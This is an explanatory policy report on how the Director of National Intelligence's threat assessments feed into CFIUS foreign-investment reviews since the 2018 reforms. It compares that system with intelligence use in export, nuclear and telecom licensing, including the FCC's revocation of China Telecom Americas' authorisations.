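The 2007 Act described the content of the DNI's analysis in two sentences. In August 2018, Congress replaced them with a longer set of rules in section 1712 of the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act. These rules, now in 50 U.S.C. § 4565(b)(4), cover what the analysis must contain, when a shorter product can replace it, and who receives a copy afterwards. An edition of the U.S. Code that includes the first 73 laws of the present Congress lists only one later amendment to section 4565, from January 2021. It changed the notices that CFIUS sends to Congress and did not change the DNI's duties.

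### What the analysis must contain

The DNI must still quickly and thoroughly analyse any threat that a covered transaction poses. In 2018 Congress added a duty to identify "any recognized gaps in the collection of intelligence" that bear on the analysis. If that duty had existed during the Dubai ports dispute, the DNI's assessment would have had to list gaps like those the Coast Guard recorded in a separate document.

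ODNI's directive on analytic standards already required analysts to explain the limits of their information, so the new duty probably changed little for careful analysts. But the statutory duty is harder to remove, because that would take an act of Congress rather than a revision by ODNI.

The word "recognized" limits the duty to gaps that analysts know about, such as not knowing who owns the last fifth of an investment fund. They cannot report a hidden partner whom nobody suspects. The law also does not require the DNI to judge how much a gap matters. Without that judgment, a list of unknowns could be hard for a department to use, since almost every buyer has some lender or minor shareholder whom no agency has looked into.

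Intelligence analysts usually need a department's help to ask the buyer for missing information. The Treasury designates a lead agency for each case, and Executive Order 11858, which governs CFIUS's procedures, allows committee members to communicate with the parties only through that agency or in its presence. According to CFIUS, the parties must answer follow-up questions within three business days unless the Treasury grants them more time. A question about ownership might therefore take a week to resolve, but the buyer probably couldn't answer one about a foreign ministry's plans.

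The DNI must also seek the views of "all affected or appropriate" intelligence agencies and incorporate them into the analysis. The 2007 wording already required the DNI to seek and incorporate those views, but not specifically into the analysis. The new wording makes it harder to leave one agency's doubts in a separate paper, as happened with the Coast Guard's.

Congress did not require the agencies to agree. If the NSA thinks a buyer is a front for a foreign spy service and the CIA does not, the DNI can report the disagreement. That would be more useful than a compromise view, which would hide the NSA's alarm from the departments.

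### Updates after a deal closes

Because a mitigation agreement can last for years and a threat assessment describes a buyer at only one moment, the lead agency can ask the DNI to update the assessment for any deal with such an agreement, and the DNI must do so. This update requirement was the only part of section 1712 that did not take effect immediately, because Congress allowed up to 18 months to prepare for it.

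Updated assessments help officials decide whether an agreement is still necessary. The Treasury and the lead agency must review each agreement periodically and end or amend it if the threat no longer justifies it. If the foreign ministry that provided most of a fund's money sold its stake, an updated assessment might justify dropping an expensive outside monitor. If the update showed a worse threat, the lead agency could try to negotiate stricter terms, but the buyer would have less reason to agree because it would already own the company.

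The DNI has a duty to update an assessment only if the lead agency asks, so an assessment can become outdated if nobody requests a new one. The duty does not cover deals that CFIUS cleared without an agreement. CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal if a party gave it false or incomplete information, or if a party seriously breached its mitigation terms and no other remedy would work. New intelligence that a buyer has become dangerous is not enough by itself to reopen a deal, though it might reveal that the buyer hid something important when it filed.

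### Protecting the analysis from its readers

The 2018 Act requires CFIUS to ensure that its processes preserve the DNI's ability to produce analysis that is "independent, objective" and consistent with the intelligence community's professional standards. This duty falls on the committee, whose members use the assessment and may want it to support their positions. ODNI can discipline an analyst who slants a judgement, but it has no authority over a Treasury official who presses for a milder draft to help a deal go through, or a Defense official who presses for a harsher one to stop it.

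The statute does not list what CFIUS must avoid. It can sensibly be read to bar departments from editing the DNI's conclusions but let them ask questions, since the law elsewhere lets the committee request additional information. The Act provides no penalty or complaints procedure specific to this duty. The duty binds only the committee, so it does not cover pressure from the President, who appoints the DNI.

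Congress also kept the intelligence agencies' own interests separate from the threat analysis. A deal can disrupt an agency's work even if the buyer is harmless. The agency might have to replace the company as an equipment supplier, or it might run a facility next to a building included in the deal. The DNI may send CFIUS a separate assessment of any such operational impact and describe what the agencies have done or will do to reduce it.

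The separation is useful because an agency whose work would suffer from the acquisition has a stake in the outcome. If the threat assessment included that agency's objections, readers could not easily tell whether the buyer was dangerous or just inconvenient to the agency.

Once a case is over, CFIUS must send the full threat analysis to the Senate and House intelligence committees. Committee members can then compare what the DNI wrote with what CFIUS did. They receive the analysis too late to affect the deal, but officials who clear a transaction despite an alarming assessment know that Congress will see that assessment.

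The formal notice that a deal has cleared goes to a different group of lawmakers: party leaders, the committees that oversee the Treasury's work on foreign investment, and those that oversee the lead agency. The notice certifies that no security concerns remain unresolved, but the statute does not require CFIUS to attach the threat analysis. Lawmakers who know to ask can request a briefing, classified if necessary.

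### When a shorter product is enough

The DNI may send CFIUS basic threat information instead of a full analysis if any of these conditions applies:

- The deal is a purchase, lease or concession of real estate, such as land at a port or near a military base.
- The DNI has completed a full analysis of every foreign party to the deal within the previous 12 months.
- The deal meets other criteria that CFIUS and the DNI have agreed on.

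Workload is the likely reason. In the findings of the 2018 Act, Congress noted that the number of deals CFIUS reviewed grew by 55% from 2011 to 2016, while the staff assigned to them grew by 11%. The Act also gave CFIUS more kinds of deals to review.

The shorter product saves time partly because fewer rules apply to it. The requirements to name collection gaps, gather other agencies' views, meet the 30-day deadline and deliver the product to the intelligence committees apply only to the full analysis. The independence provision also refers only to the full analysis. The DNI may still include gaps and dissenting views in a short memorandum, or write a full analysis instead, but the statute does not require either.

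The 12-month rule mainly helps with frequent buyers. If the DNI analysed a fund in March 2026, a short memorandum could cover its next purchase in December. If a partner joined the December deal, the DNI would have to do a full analysis unless it had recently analysed that partner too. Only full analyses count towards the 12 months, so the DNI could not use the December memorandum to justify another short one the following November.

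A recent analysis of the same buyer can still miss the threat posed by a new deal. CFIUS's risk matrix describes threat differently in each category. For supply problems, it refers to a foreign person's intent and capability to restrict what the government can buy. For deals near sensitive sites, it refers to the intent and capability to exploit the location. If the fund's March deal was for a maker of parking-garage sensors, the analysts may not have asked whether any ministry behind the fund needed missile sensors. The DNI would then have to notice the difference and either add to the memorandum or start a full analysis.

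The rule also covers many deals that parties withdraw and file again. The Congressional Research Service counted 49 withdrawals during investigations in 2024, and most of those parties refiled. If the DNI had already analysed every foreign party in full, the new filing would usually qualify for the shorter product. This seems reasonable when little has changed, though refiled deals are often hard to assess.

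The real estate exception is harder to justify by arguing that the cases are minor. In 2024 the President ordered MineOne, a company planning to mine cryptocurrency, to give up land in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Decisions on such deals can depend on what a buyer could observe from the site, and the departments that run nearby facilities may be best placed to judge that. But if the buyer's intentions are in doubt, the committee needs a thorough analysis just as much as it would if the buyer were acquiring a company.

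Congress did not limit the criteria that CFIUS and the DNI can agree on, or require them to publish any. The agreement could therefore exempt a narrow set of routine deals or most of the caseload. Requiring the DNI's consent gives some protection, because the committee cannot impose a shorter product on a Director who objects.

### One case, day by day

The 2018 Act gave the analysts and the committee more time. The table shows the latest date for each step, assuming the investigation begins on the last day of the review. If a review or investigation would end on a weekend or holiday, CFIUS extends it to the next business day.

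| | 2007 Act | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS accepts the notice | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Full threat assessment due | Day 20 | Day 30 |
| Review ends | Day 30 | Day 45 |
| Investigation ends, if there is one | Day 75 | Day 90 |
| Investigation ends after an extension | No extension | Day 105 |
| President must announce a decision | Day 90 | Day 105, or day 120 after an extension |

For the hypothetical fund that wants to buy a missile-sensor maker, the work would start before day 0. The law firm Dechert estimates in its guide *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) that companies need two to four weeks to prepare a filing, after which CFIUS reviews a draft. If the parties agree that CFIUS has power over the deal, officials must comment on the notice or accept it within ten business days. During this period, the Treasury can, after consulting the committee, ask the DNI to begin analysing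 the fund.

CFIUS accepts the notice on day 0, and the assessment arrives on day 30 with a warning that the owners of the last fifth of the fund are unknown. The next day the Defense Department, as lead agency, asks the fund's lawyers who they are. The lawyers answer within the week, and the DNI can amend the assessment if the agencies learn something from the answer. On day 45 Defense still has concerns, so CFIUS opens an investigation, during which the intelligence agencies must keep collecting and passing on relevant information while Defense tries to negotiate terms.

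Day 90 is the usual limit because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commencement of investigation* (2020) requires the investigation to start by the end of the review. If the investigation starts earlier, it must finish earlier. CFIUS can also refer a case to the President at any point, which starts the President's 15 days to decide. A referral on day 50 would require a decision by day 65.

The investigation can be extended once, by 15 days, and only in "extraordinary circumstances". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* (2020) defines these as a force majeure event, such as a natural disaster, or a need to protect national security. The head or deputy head of the lead agency must sign the request, and the Treasury decides whether to grant it. If analysts expect an important report on day 95, the DNI has to persuade the lead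 agency to ask for more time.

Both laws allow a full assessment to take two thirds of the initial review, which is 20 days out of 30 under the earlier law and 30 out of 45 under the 2018 law. The departments' remaining time grew from 10 days to 15. This is still tight, but they can do much of their own work while they wait for the assessment. Defense engineers, for example, can find out whether another factory makes the same sensor without knowing who owns the fund.

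The last 15 days of the review matter because many cases end with the review. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) reports that CFIUS cleared about 67% of covered transactions in the first stage in 2025, after adjusting for government shutdowns. That figure includes both full notices and declarations. For full notices, the Congressional Research Service counted 116 investigations for 209 notices in 2024.

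CFIUS must respond to a declaration within 30 days, so an assessment delivered at its own 30-day deadline would leave the departments no time to read it. The DNI has to work faster than the law requires, unless CFIUS and the DNI agree that some of these cases need only basic threat information. CFIUS can also ask the parties to file a full notice, which starts a longer review.

The deadlines for the DNI's analysis and the committee's work pause when Congress fails to fund the government. In 2026, funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed from February 14 to April 30. For a notice accepted on February 4, the DNI would have used ten of the 30 days before the lapse began, so the assessment would have been due around May 20. The President's 15-day deadline is in a different subsection and, on a literal reading, does not pause.

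The lapse also delayed cases after it ended. In *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the law firm Covington reported a substantial backlog. It said easy cases were still moving on time, but complicated ones were harder to analyse and coordinate. Mondaq's *CFIUS Un-Tolled Filing Reviews Resume After 76-Day Funding Lapse* noted that officials could stagger the start of reviews by sending comments on some notices instead of accepting them. This would let riskier deals go first, and could also give analysts more time on the cases that waited.

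### From threat assessment to risk analysis

If CFIUS decides to suspend a deal, refer it to the President or impose conditions on it, the committee must base that decision on its own risk analysis, which covers threat, vulnerability and consequence. The DNI's assessment is one part of that analysis. The 2007 law had required a risk analysis only for mitigation, and described it as an analysis of "the threat to national security". In 2018 Congress separated the three parts and changed "threat" to "risk" in several other places.

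Executive Order 11858, as amended in 2008, had already used the three-part approach for mitigation. Under the order, a department that wants conditions on a deal must first give the committee a written statement that identifies the risk and sets out the measures it considers necessary. The department must take the DNI's analysis into account when it describes the threat.

In the missile-sensor case, Defense would combine the DNI's account of the fund with its own findings about the company, then explain how its proposed terms would reduce the danger. If CFIUS approved, Defense would negotiate those terms with the fund. CFIUS could accept the negotiated terms only if it decided that they resolved the security concerns, considering whether officials could verify and enforce compliance.

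The committee can take the DNI's analysis into account without agreeing with it. Any member may make its own inquiries, and Defense might think the fund more dangerous than the DNI does. Defense could argue this with its own evidence, but the other departments could compare that evidence with the DNI's analysis, and Defense would need to explain a large difference.

The President's legal test for blocking a deal mostly concerns what the buyer might do, so it is closer to the subject of the DNI's threat assessment than the committee's three-part analysis is. When the vulnerability is severe but the threat is vague, it may therefore be easier to justify conditions on the deal than a prohibition.

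The law does not require a risk analysis to clear a deal. The Treasury and the lead agency must certify to Congress that they considered every relevant factor and that no concern remains, but they need not set out the threat, vulnerability and consequence in the detail required to stop a deal. This lighter requirement suits a system meant to welcome foreign investment, but it also means a weak or late threat assessment tends to favour the buyer.

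### When the members disagree

At the end of the review, a single department can send a case to a full investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of whether to undertake an investigation* (2020), the department only has to advise the Treasury that it believes the deal threatens national security and that the threat has not been mitigated. The rule excludes ex officio members, so neither the DNI nor the Secretary of Labor can do this. Congress also did not revive the House's 2007 proposal to let especially complex intelligence concerns trigger an investigation.

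A department that still has concerns must recommend suspension, conditions or referral to the President, and contribute to the risk analysis that supports its recommendation. If the committee cannot agree, members who prefer a different course must justify it in writing and, where appropriate, produce their own risk analysis. This makes dissent more work than simply objecting in a meeting. It should also expose a department that objects for commercial reasons, since the department would have to explain what the threat was.

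If CFIUS cannot decide whether to recommend a prohibition, the case goes to the President. The Treasury Secretary then submits a report that sets out the differing views. The DNI takes no position on the outcome, but several of those views are likely to draw on the threat assessment.

The DNI's lack of a vote matters more than it would if the committee decided by majority, since one vote among ten would seldom change the result. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Key Questions Answered* (2025) calls the committee a "consensus-driven interagency group", so a vote would let the DNI hold up a deal. As a nonvoting member, the DNI cannot stop the committee from clearing a deal, even after describing a serious threat.

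Consensus also gives the DNI more chances to persuade someone. Nine voting members read the assessment, and any one of them can force the investigation if the assessment convinces it that the danger is real. If a department's own intelligence office thinks the DNI's assessment is too mild, it can take its concerns to its Secretary, who has a vote.

The DNI can supplement the assessment without waiting for a request, so new evidence can reach the committee late in a case. A Director who thinks the departments have misunderstood a finding can write again to explain it and say what would probably happen if the deal went through. The explanation must remain analysis, however, and a Director who repeatedly warns about one deal may appear to want it stopped.

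## Intelligence in export, telecom and nuclear licensing

CFIUS reviews the purchase of a business, whereas a licensing agency decides whether a company may do something at all, such as ship sensitive equipment abroad, run a reactor or carry international phone calls. An AI licence would work in much the same way as these licences. American licensing agencies have used intelligence for decades, but they get it in different ways, and few have an exact equivalent of the DNI's role on CFIUS.

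### Export licences: a seat without a vote

A US company needs a licence from the Department of Commerce to sell certain sensitive goods and technology abroad. Officials mainly want to know who will receive the goods and what the recipient will do with them, and are usually not worried about the applicant.

President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) set out how the government should handle export license applications. The Commerce Department kept the final decision, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could review any application. Each had 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Reviewers that recommended denial had to give reasons and cite the law behind them, and those that missed the deadline were treated as having no objection.

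If the departments disagreed, the case went to the Operating Committee. Its chair, whom Commerce appointed, heard the departments' views and decided alone. A department that lost could appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which consisted mostly of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. Both the assistant secretaries' committee and the Board decided by majority vote. A Senate-confirmed official had to sign the first appeal and the head of the department had to sign later ones, which presumably discouraged appeals over small matters.

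The government had 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President. The order divided these into 9 days for Commerce's first checks, 30 for the departments, 14 for the Operating Committee, 11 for each of the two higher bodies and 5 for each of the three appeals. The wait could be longer, because the clock stopped while officials waited for missing information or for promises from a foreign government. It also stopped during a "prelicense check", in which officials tried to establish the identity and reliability of the foreign recipient. The order set short deadlines for requesting a check and for analysing its results, but none for the check itself.

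Intelligence officials sat on all three bodies without a vote. The CIA's Nonproliferation Center, which tracked the spread of dangerous weapons, had a representative on the two lower committees. The Director of Central Intelligence, who led the intelligence community before Congress created the DNI, sat on the Board. President George H. W. Bush had given the Director that seat in a 1991 order, so the idea of an intelligence chief advising without a vote predates the DNI's seat on CFIUS by at least 16 years. The Board's rules in a 2021 edition of the U.S. Code, hosted by Justia, still give the seat to the Director of Central Intelligence, a title that had been out of date for more than 15 years.

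The seat was seriously limited because the Operating Committee saw only the cases on which departments disagreed. If every department accepted a sale, the CIA's representative had no formal occasion to object. Clinton's order also did not require anyone to write an intelligence assessment of an application. Commerce could ask another agency to review an application, and the departments could consult their own intelligence offices, but the order required neither.

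The Director of Central Intelligence had more power in one respect than the DNI has on CFIUS. Commerce had to bring a major licensing matter before the Board if any other member asked, and the order did not limit this right to voting members. Read literally, the order let the Director force a high-level discussion of a dangerous export without having a vote on the result. In 2007 the House wanted to give the DNI a similar power over CFIUS investigations, but Congress dropped the idea.

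Commerce had to tell a company if, after its first checks, it intended to deny the licence. But the order gave the company no right to see intelligence about its customer and no rights it could enforce in court.

### Nuclear plants: a description of the attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has used a different approach since 1979. Its regulations describe in general terms the attackers that a plant's guards, fences and other defences must be able to defeat "with high assurance". These descriptions are called "design basis threats", a term that comes from engineering. Engineers design a reactor to survive an earthquake of a certain size, and its owner must likewise prepare for an attack of a certain strength.

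The NRC has two of these descriptions, according to its web page *Threat Assessment*. One describes attackers who want to sabotage a facility and release radiation, and the other describes thieves who want material for a nuclear weapon. The descriptions apply to nuclear power plants and some facilities that handle nuclear fuel.

The NRC has its own staff who follow intelligence on terrorist tactics and keep in regular contact with the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Every 12 months they write a threat review and give their conclusions to the commissioners. If significant information casts doubt on a design basis threat, they must tell the commissioners immediately. They also send advisories to selected licensees about threats those licensees should know of. Most of the underlying analysis is secret.

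The NRC's commissioners decide what goes into the design basis threat, partly as a matter of policy. Intelligence can help them judge how many attackers might come and what weapons they might carry, but it cannot settle how much of the defence a private company should pay for. When the NRC raised its requirements in 2003, the commissioners considered how to divide responsibility between licensees and federal, state and local authorities. The government might know of a threat worse than the design basis and decide that it, rather than the licensee, should be responsible for stopping it.

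A fixed description can also become outdated. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the design basis threat in the 1990s was a single team of three people with help from one "passive" insider, who could supply information but would not join the attack. It had hardly changed since the 1970s. The conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people, and that terrorists were not willing to die. The September 11 attacks, in which 19 hijackers died, refuted both assumptions, the first of which was about the agencies' own performance.

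The NRC consulted government agencies and the industry and reviewed an analysis of intelligence about potential attackers. It imposed tougher requirements by order on April 29, 2003, more than 19 months after the September 11 attacks. Congress then told the NRC to revise the design basis threats through a formal rulemaking, with public comment. The U.S. Code's *Design basis threat rulemaking* required it to consider the 2001 attacks and an assessment of physical, cyber and biochemical threats, among other things. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) put the new requirements into its general regulations.

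This approach avoids much of the unfairness of secret evidence because the intelligence is not about the licensee. A plant's owner does not need to rebut a claim about terrorists' weapons to clear its name. If it thinks the requirement is excessive, it can say so when the NRC asks for comments, and its competitors must meet the same standard.

### Telecom licences: Executive Order 13913

A company that wants to carry calls or data between the United States and other countries needs an authorisation under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a civilian regulator, grants the authorisation if it would serve the public interest, which includes national security. Since the 1990s, the FCC has asked other parts of the government about the risks of foreign-owned applicants. For years, the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security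 answered through an informal group known as Team Telecom.

In April 2020, President Donald Trump's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) turned this group into a formal committee that assesses foreign participation in the US telecom industry. Most people still call it Team Telecom. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members, though the President can add more. The DNI is one of 11 named advisers.

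The DNI must write a threat assessment for every application or existing licence that the committee reviews, and must include the views of other intelligence agencies "as appropriate". The assessment is due 30 days after the chair decides that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions, or 30 days after the chair asks for it, whichever comes first. The law firm HWG (2020) saw this deadline as fixing a defect in the old process.

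The committee has 120 days for its first review, starting when the applicant's answers are complete. If standard conditions would not deal with the risk, it has another 90 days. The DNI gets 30 days, as in a CFIUS case, but the departments then have at least 90 days left in the first review instead of 15.

In other ways the order protects the analysis less than the CFIUS statute does. It does not require the DNI to identify collection gaps or the committee to preserve the DNI's independence. A later President could also withdraw the order. In 2020 a Senate subcommittee recommended that Congress put Team Telecom into law, according to *US Senate Subcommittee Calls for Team Telecom Reform*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

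The order also lets the DNI argue about how to respond to a threat after describing it, a policy role that Congress ruled out at CFIUS. The DNI is one of the committee's advisers. If the committee plans to recommend a denial, a revocation or unusual conditions, the chair must notify the advisers, who have 21 days to say whether they oppose the plan. If an adviser objects, senior officials try to reach agreement. If they fail, the committee's members decide by majority vote, and the chair breaks a tie.

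The chair does not have to consult the advisers before telling the FCC that the committee has no objection to a licence, or that standard conditions would be enough. A Director who thought such a decision too lenient could send more analysis, but the order gives the Director no formal chance to oppose it.

The committee must support any recommendation with a written risk analysis and must have credible evidence of a risk before it recommends denial or conditions. It can give the FCC classified information without showing it to the applicant. The FCC makes its own decision, though it defers to the security agencies' expertise in identifying risks. It receives the DNI's findings through the committee, and the order does not guarantee that the commissioners will read the DNI's assessment itself.

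### China Telecom loses its licence

The FCC says that between 2019 and 2022 it denied or revoked the authorisations of five companies it describes as Chinese state-owned, each time on the recommendation of the security agencies. China Mobile USA was the first, in 2019. The 2021 case of China Telecom Americas shows most clearly how intelligence is handled in such a proceeding.

China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, had operated under FCC authorisations since 2001. In 2007 it signed a short letter of assurances, similar to a mitigation agreement, promising to protect American customers' records and to notify security agencies of any application it made to the FCC.

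On April 9, 2020, six departments and agencies asked the FCC to revoke China Telecom Americas' authorisations. Trump had signed an executive order formalising such reviews five days earlier, but the Department of Justice explained that the agencies had acted under the old informal arrangement. The order's requirement for a written assessment from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) therefore did not apply, and the DNI's office was not among the six.

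The agencies still used intelligence. Their public filing cited ODNI's warnings about Chinese cyberattacks and the possible use of Chinese technology firms for espionage, as Judge Harry Edwards (2022) recounted for the D.C. Circuit in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. These warnings were about China in general, but the agencies also gave the FCC a classified appendix about the case. The Justice Department announced that it would use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance.

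China Telecom learned from that announcement that the government had surveillance evidence to use against it. In a lawsuit over a CFIUS decision, the 2018 Act would have let the government withhold that fact. At the government's request, a federal trial court confirmed that the surveillance was lawful, and it refused to let the company see the evidence.

China Telecom responded to the FCC with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits, and later with another 62 pages of argument, but did not get a live hearing. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) found that the Chinese government could control the company, and that the company could intercept, disrupt or misroute American communications. It also found that the company had broken the 2007 letter, partly by failing to tell the security agencies about two applications for network routing codes, which the company dismissed as "trivial,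 ministerial filings".

The order's section on classified evidence begins with a paragraph stating that this evidence further supports the decision but is not necessary to it. The next eight numbered paragraphs are blank in the public version.

China Telecom sued, calling the danger "mere speculation". Judge Edwards and his colleagues rejected this argument in December 2022, relying on undisputed facts such as the company's ownership and its ability to reroute traffic through China. They did not rely on the classified record, and they held that written submissions were enough without a live hearing. Because the revocation stood without the secret evidence, the court vacated the trial court's disclosure ruling as moot, according to JURIST's *US appeals court rejects China state-owned company's challenge to FCC revocation* (2022). As in the TikTok case, the judges did not have to decide what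 a company may see when secret evidence is decisive.

It is hard to tell from the published order how much the intelligence mattered. The intelligence may have added little to an already strong public case, or it may have persuaded the agencies to act, after which they assembled public evidence that could survive in court. Building a public case that can stand without the intelligence helps the applicant, which at least gets something to answer, but it works best against a company like China Telecom, whose ownership and technical abilities were easy to document.

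### A small company under the new rules

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on Digitalsystem Technology shows the 2020 process applied to a much less obvious target. Digitalsystem is a California IT services company. A Chinese citizen living in the United States owns 70% of it, and an American owns the rest. The company applied for an international licence in March 2024. The committee recommended denial in April 2026, and the FCC released its refusal on July 7.

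More than 21 months passed between the FCC's referral and the committee's recommendation, although the two reviews are supposed to take at most 210 days combined. That period begins only when the applicant's answers are complete, and the committee complained that Digitalsystem's answers were conflicting, incomplete or misleading. The company replied that it was small and new to such reviews, and admitted that some of its early answers had been imprecise.

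Most of the public case about the threat concerned Chinese law. The committee argued that China could compel the majority owner to help its intelligence services even though he lives in the United States. To describe these laws, the committee quoted the public parts of a classified declaration that the government had filed against TikTok.

Digitalsystem objected that these were "generalized concerns" about China and Hong Kong. The FCC rejected the objection, noting in a footnote that the DNI writes an assessment for each application. It did not quote the assessment or describe its findings. The company could tell that the process called for an analysis of its case, but not whether that analysis contained anything specific about it.

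The company offered to keep its data out of China and Hong Kong, block remote access from mainland China, accept government inspections and hire an independent security officer. The FCC did not trust the company to keep such promises. The FCC again stated that the unclassified evidence was sufficient, but this time 45 of the order's 101 numbered paragraphs are classified and blank. The company had about a month to respond to the committee's recommendation and could respond only to the unclassified part.

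The government can sometimes make the intelligence behind a licensing decision public. In 2022 Team Telecom opposed a plan to extend an undersea cable to Cuba. Its *Recommendation of the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* had a classified annex, but it also cited a 2020 National Intelligence Council assessment of how authoritarian governments use cyber operations, which officials had declassified in October 2022. The applicants were two Delaware companies, but the committee was mainly concerned about Cuba's state telecom company, which would control the Cuban end of the cable. An applicant can thus lose a licence because of what someone else might do with the infrastructure it wants to build.

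### Assessing one case or every case

The three systems differ on who the intelligence is about and how much of it the applicant can see.

| | Export licences (1995 order) | Nuclear plants | Telecom licences (2020 order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | Mainly the foreign recipient | A hypothetical attacker | The applicant, its owners and partners, and governments that could use them |
| Per case or standing | Per case, but intelligence officials have a formal role only in disputes | Standing, with a yearly review | Per case, with a written assessment every time |
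| Who decides | Commerce, with appeals up to the President | The NRC | The FCC, after the committee's recommendation |
| What the applicant sees | No intelligence, under the order | A general description in public rules, and sometimes threat advisories | The unclassified reasons, apart from other companies' secrets |

A per-case assessment can reveal facts that matter for only one applicant, such as a partner in Hong Kong or an owner with a hidden sponsor. But it takes analysts' time for every application, and the most specific findings are often those the government most wants to keep secret. A standing assessment takes less work per licence and lets companies know the standard before they apply. However, it cannot identify an unusually dangerous applicant, and one mistaken assumption in it affects every licensee.

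Regulators can use both lists and case-by-case assessments. The FCC also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and services that security agencies have found to pose an unacceptable risk, and has proposed further rules based on it (FCC, 2026). A telecom company can check the list before it buys equipment, without waiting for an assessment. The DNI's analysts can then spend their time on questions that can't be answered with a list, such as who really controls the company.

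Per-case assessments also become outdated once the licence is granted. China Telecom was already state-owned when it got its first authorisation in 2001, but, as Edwards noted, the government's main security concern later shifted from terrorism to Chinese cyberattacks. The 2020 order lets the committee reopen an existing licence by majority vote, and the DNI must then write a new assessment, but the order sets no schedule for these reviews. The Senate subcommittee wanted Congress to require periodic review and renewal of foreign carriers' licences, which would give analysts a regular reason to reassess the threat, much as the NRC's staff do every year.

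## 2018 to 2026: How the assessments have worked

Threat assessments are classified, so nobody outside the government can evaluate them. The public record includes the number of cases CFIUS handled and some information about the people who worked on them. For one famous deal, it also shows how the departments were divided and what two presidents did.

### What the annual reports count

CFIUS gives these totals in its annual report to Congress for 2025, which came out in August 2026.

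| Year | Declarations | Notices | Investigations | Notices withdrawn during investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 229 | 158 | 64 |
| 2019 | 94 | 231 | 113 | 30 |
| 2020 | 126 | 187 | 88 | 28 |
| 2021 | 164 | 272 | 130 | 72 |
| 2022 | 154 | 286 | 163 | 87 |
| 2023 | 109 | 233 | 128 | 57 |
| 2024 | 116 | 209 | 116 | 49 |
| 2025 | 140 | 207 | 114 | 58 |

Filings with CFIUS peaked at 440 in 2022 and fell to 347 in 2025. The number of deals was lower, because one deal can be counted two or three times. In 2025, the parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled in 51 of those cases, and CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 declarations.

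CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices in 2025, but it cleared only 15 of those deals with a mitigation agreement or order. Most of the other conditions applied to deals that the parties were abandoning, or reduced risks while a review was under way. For 2016, Treasury officials told GAO that 18 of 172 notices had led to mitigation.

CFIUS's annual report omits the number of threat assessments the DNI wrote, the number of cases that got only basic threat information, and how often the DNI missed the 30-day deadline. Congress requires some detailed figures, such as the average number of business days CFIUS took to comment on a draft notice (5.35 in 2025) and to accept a formal one (3.44), but not these. The list of required contents has not changed since 2018, so CFIUS did not have to include the missing figures in earlier editions either.

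The caseload is a poor substitute for the missing numbers because the DNI may send the shorter product in some cases, such as the 14 real estate filings in 2025. The 347 filings could have produced a few hundred full assessments or far fewer. A larger number of assessments would not mean that they were good.

The published timings do not show whether late assessments slow reviews. Reviews that ended without an investigation took a median of 45 days, the legal limit, after CFIUS subtracted the days when funding lapses stopped the clock. Late assessments could explain this, but so could officials who see no reason to finish early. In 2025, eight notices got the 15-day extension reserved for extraordinary circumstances, and CFIUS did not explain why.

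Each year the intelligence agencies also examine whether foreign governments are coordinating purchases of American companies with critical technology. They had 166 cases to consider for 2025. CFIUS published the number of cases by country, but said that a meaningful summary of the agencies' conclusions "cannot be provided on an unclassified basis". It did publish their judgement that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to collect critical US technology. That judgement is about espionage in general, and "extremely likely" is not a term on the fixed scale in ODNI's analytic standards.

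Congress receives more than the public does. Its intelligence committees get the full assessments, and a 2019 law (*50 U.S.C. § 3370a*) requires a working group chaired by the DNI to report on foreign investment risks at least every two years. The group must describe major current and projected threats, so Congress should have a standing assessment to read alongside the individual ones.

### Staff and workload before the cuts

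The best-known workload figures for CFIUS leave out the people who write the threat assessments. The 2018 Act's comparison of caseload and staff growth matches one that GAO published in February 2018. GAO counted 91 staff, but only at the nine voting members, ranging from 23 at the Justice Department to one at the Office of the US Trade Representative. The count did not include ODNI, so the comparison cannot show whether intelligence analysts were overstretched.

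Officials told GAO in interviews that it had become harder to find out who ultimately owned a buyer, and that in some countries they struggled to tell private control from state control. Treasury officials added that complicated business arrangements could create "indirect threats" that also needed analysis. These are questions about the buyer, so the extra work probably fell partly on the intelligence agencies.

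GAO also examined staffing at the departments that use the assessments. BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Should Boost CFIUS Foreign Investment Reviews, GAO Says* (2018) reports that the Defense Department helped to lead 99 cases in 2017, about 57% more than in 2012, while its staffing lagged. In July 2018, GAO recommended that the department assess what resources it needed. In 2024, GAO found that CFIUS had still not coordinated on staffing. The Treasury planned to roughly double the staff who monitor mitigation agreements, but it based that plan on an estimate instead of an assessment of its needs.

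Public documents do not make clear which office drafts the assessments today. An appendix to the 2025 annual report lists a "Community Acquisition Risk Section" among the intelligence offices that helped with the report's chapter on critical technologies. Its name suggests that it succeeded the center that wrote the assessments in 2006. However, the appendix places the section under the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, which became part of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center in 2014, so the list may be out of date.

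If the section does belong to that center, it is part of an organization that the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized in September 2022. The committee found that the center lacked a clear mission and sufficient resources, and that its place inside ODNI might slow its response to threats. These findings concern the center's counterintelligence work as a whole and do not show that CFIUS assessments were weak.

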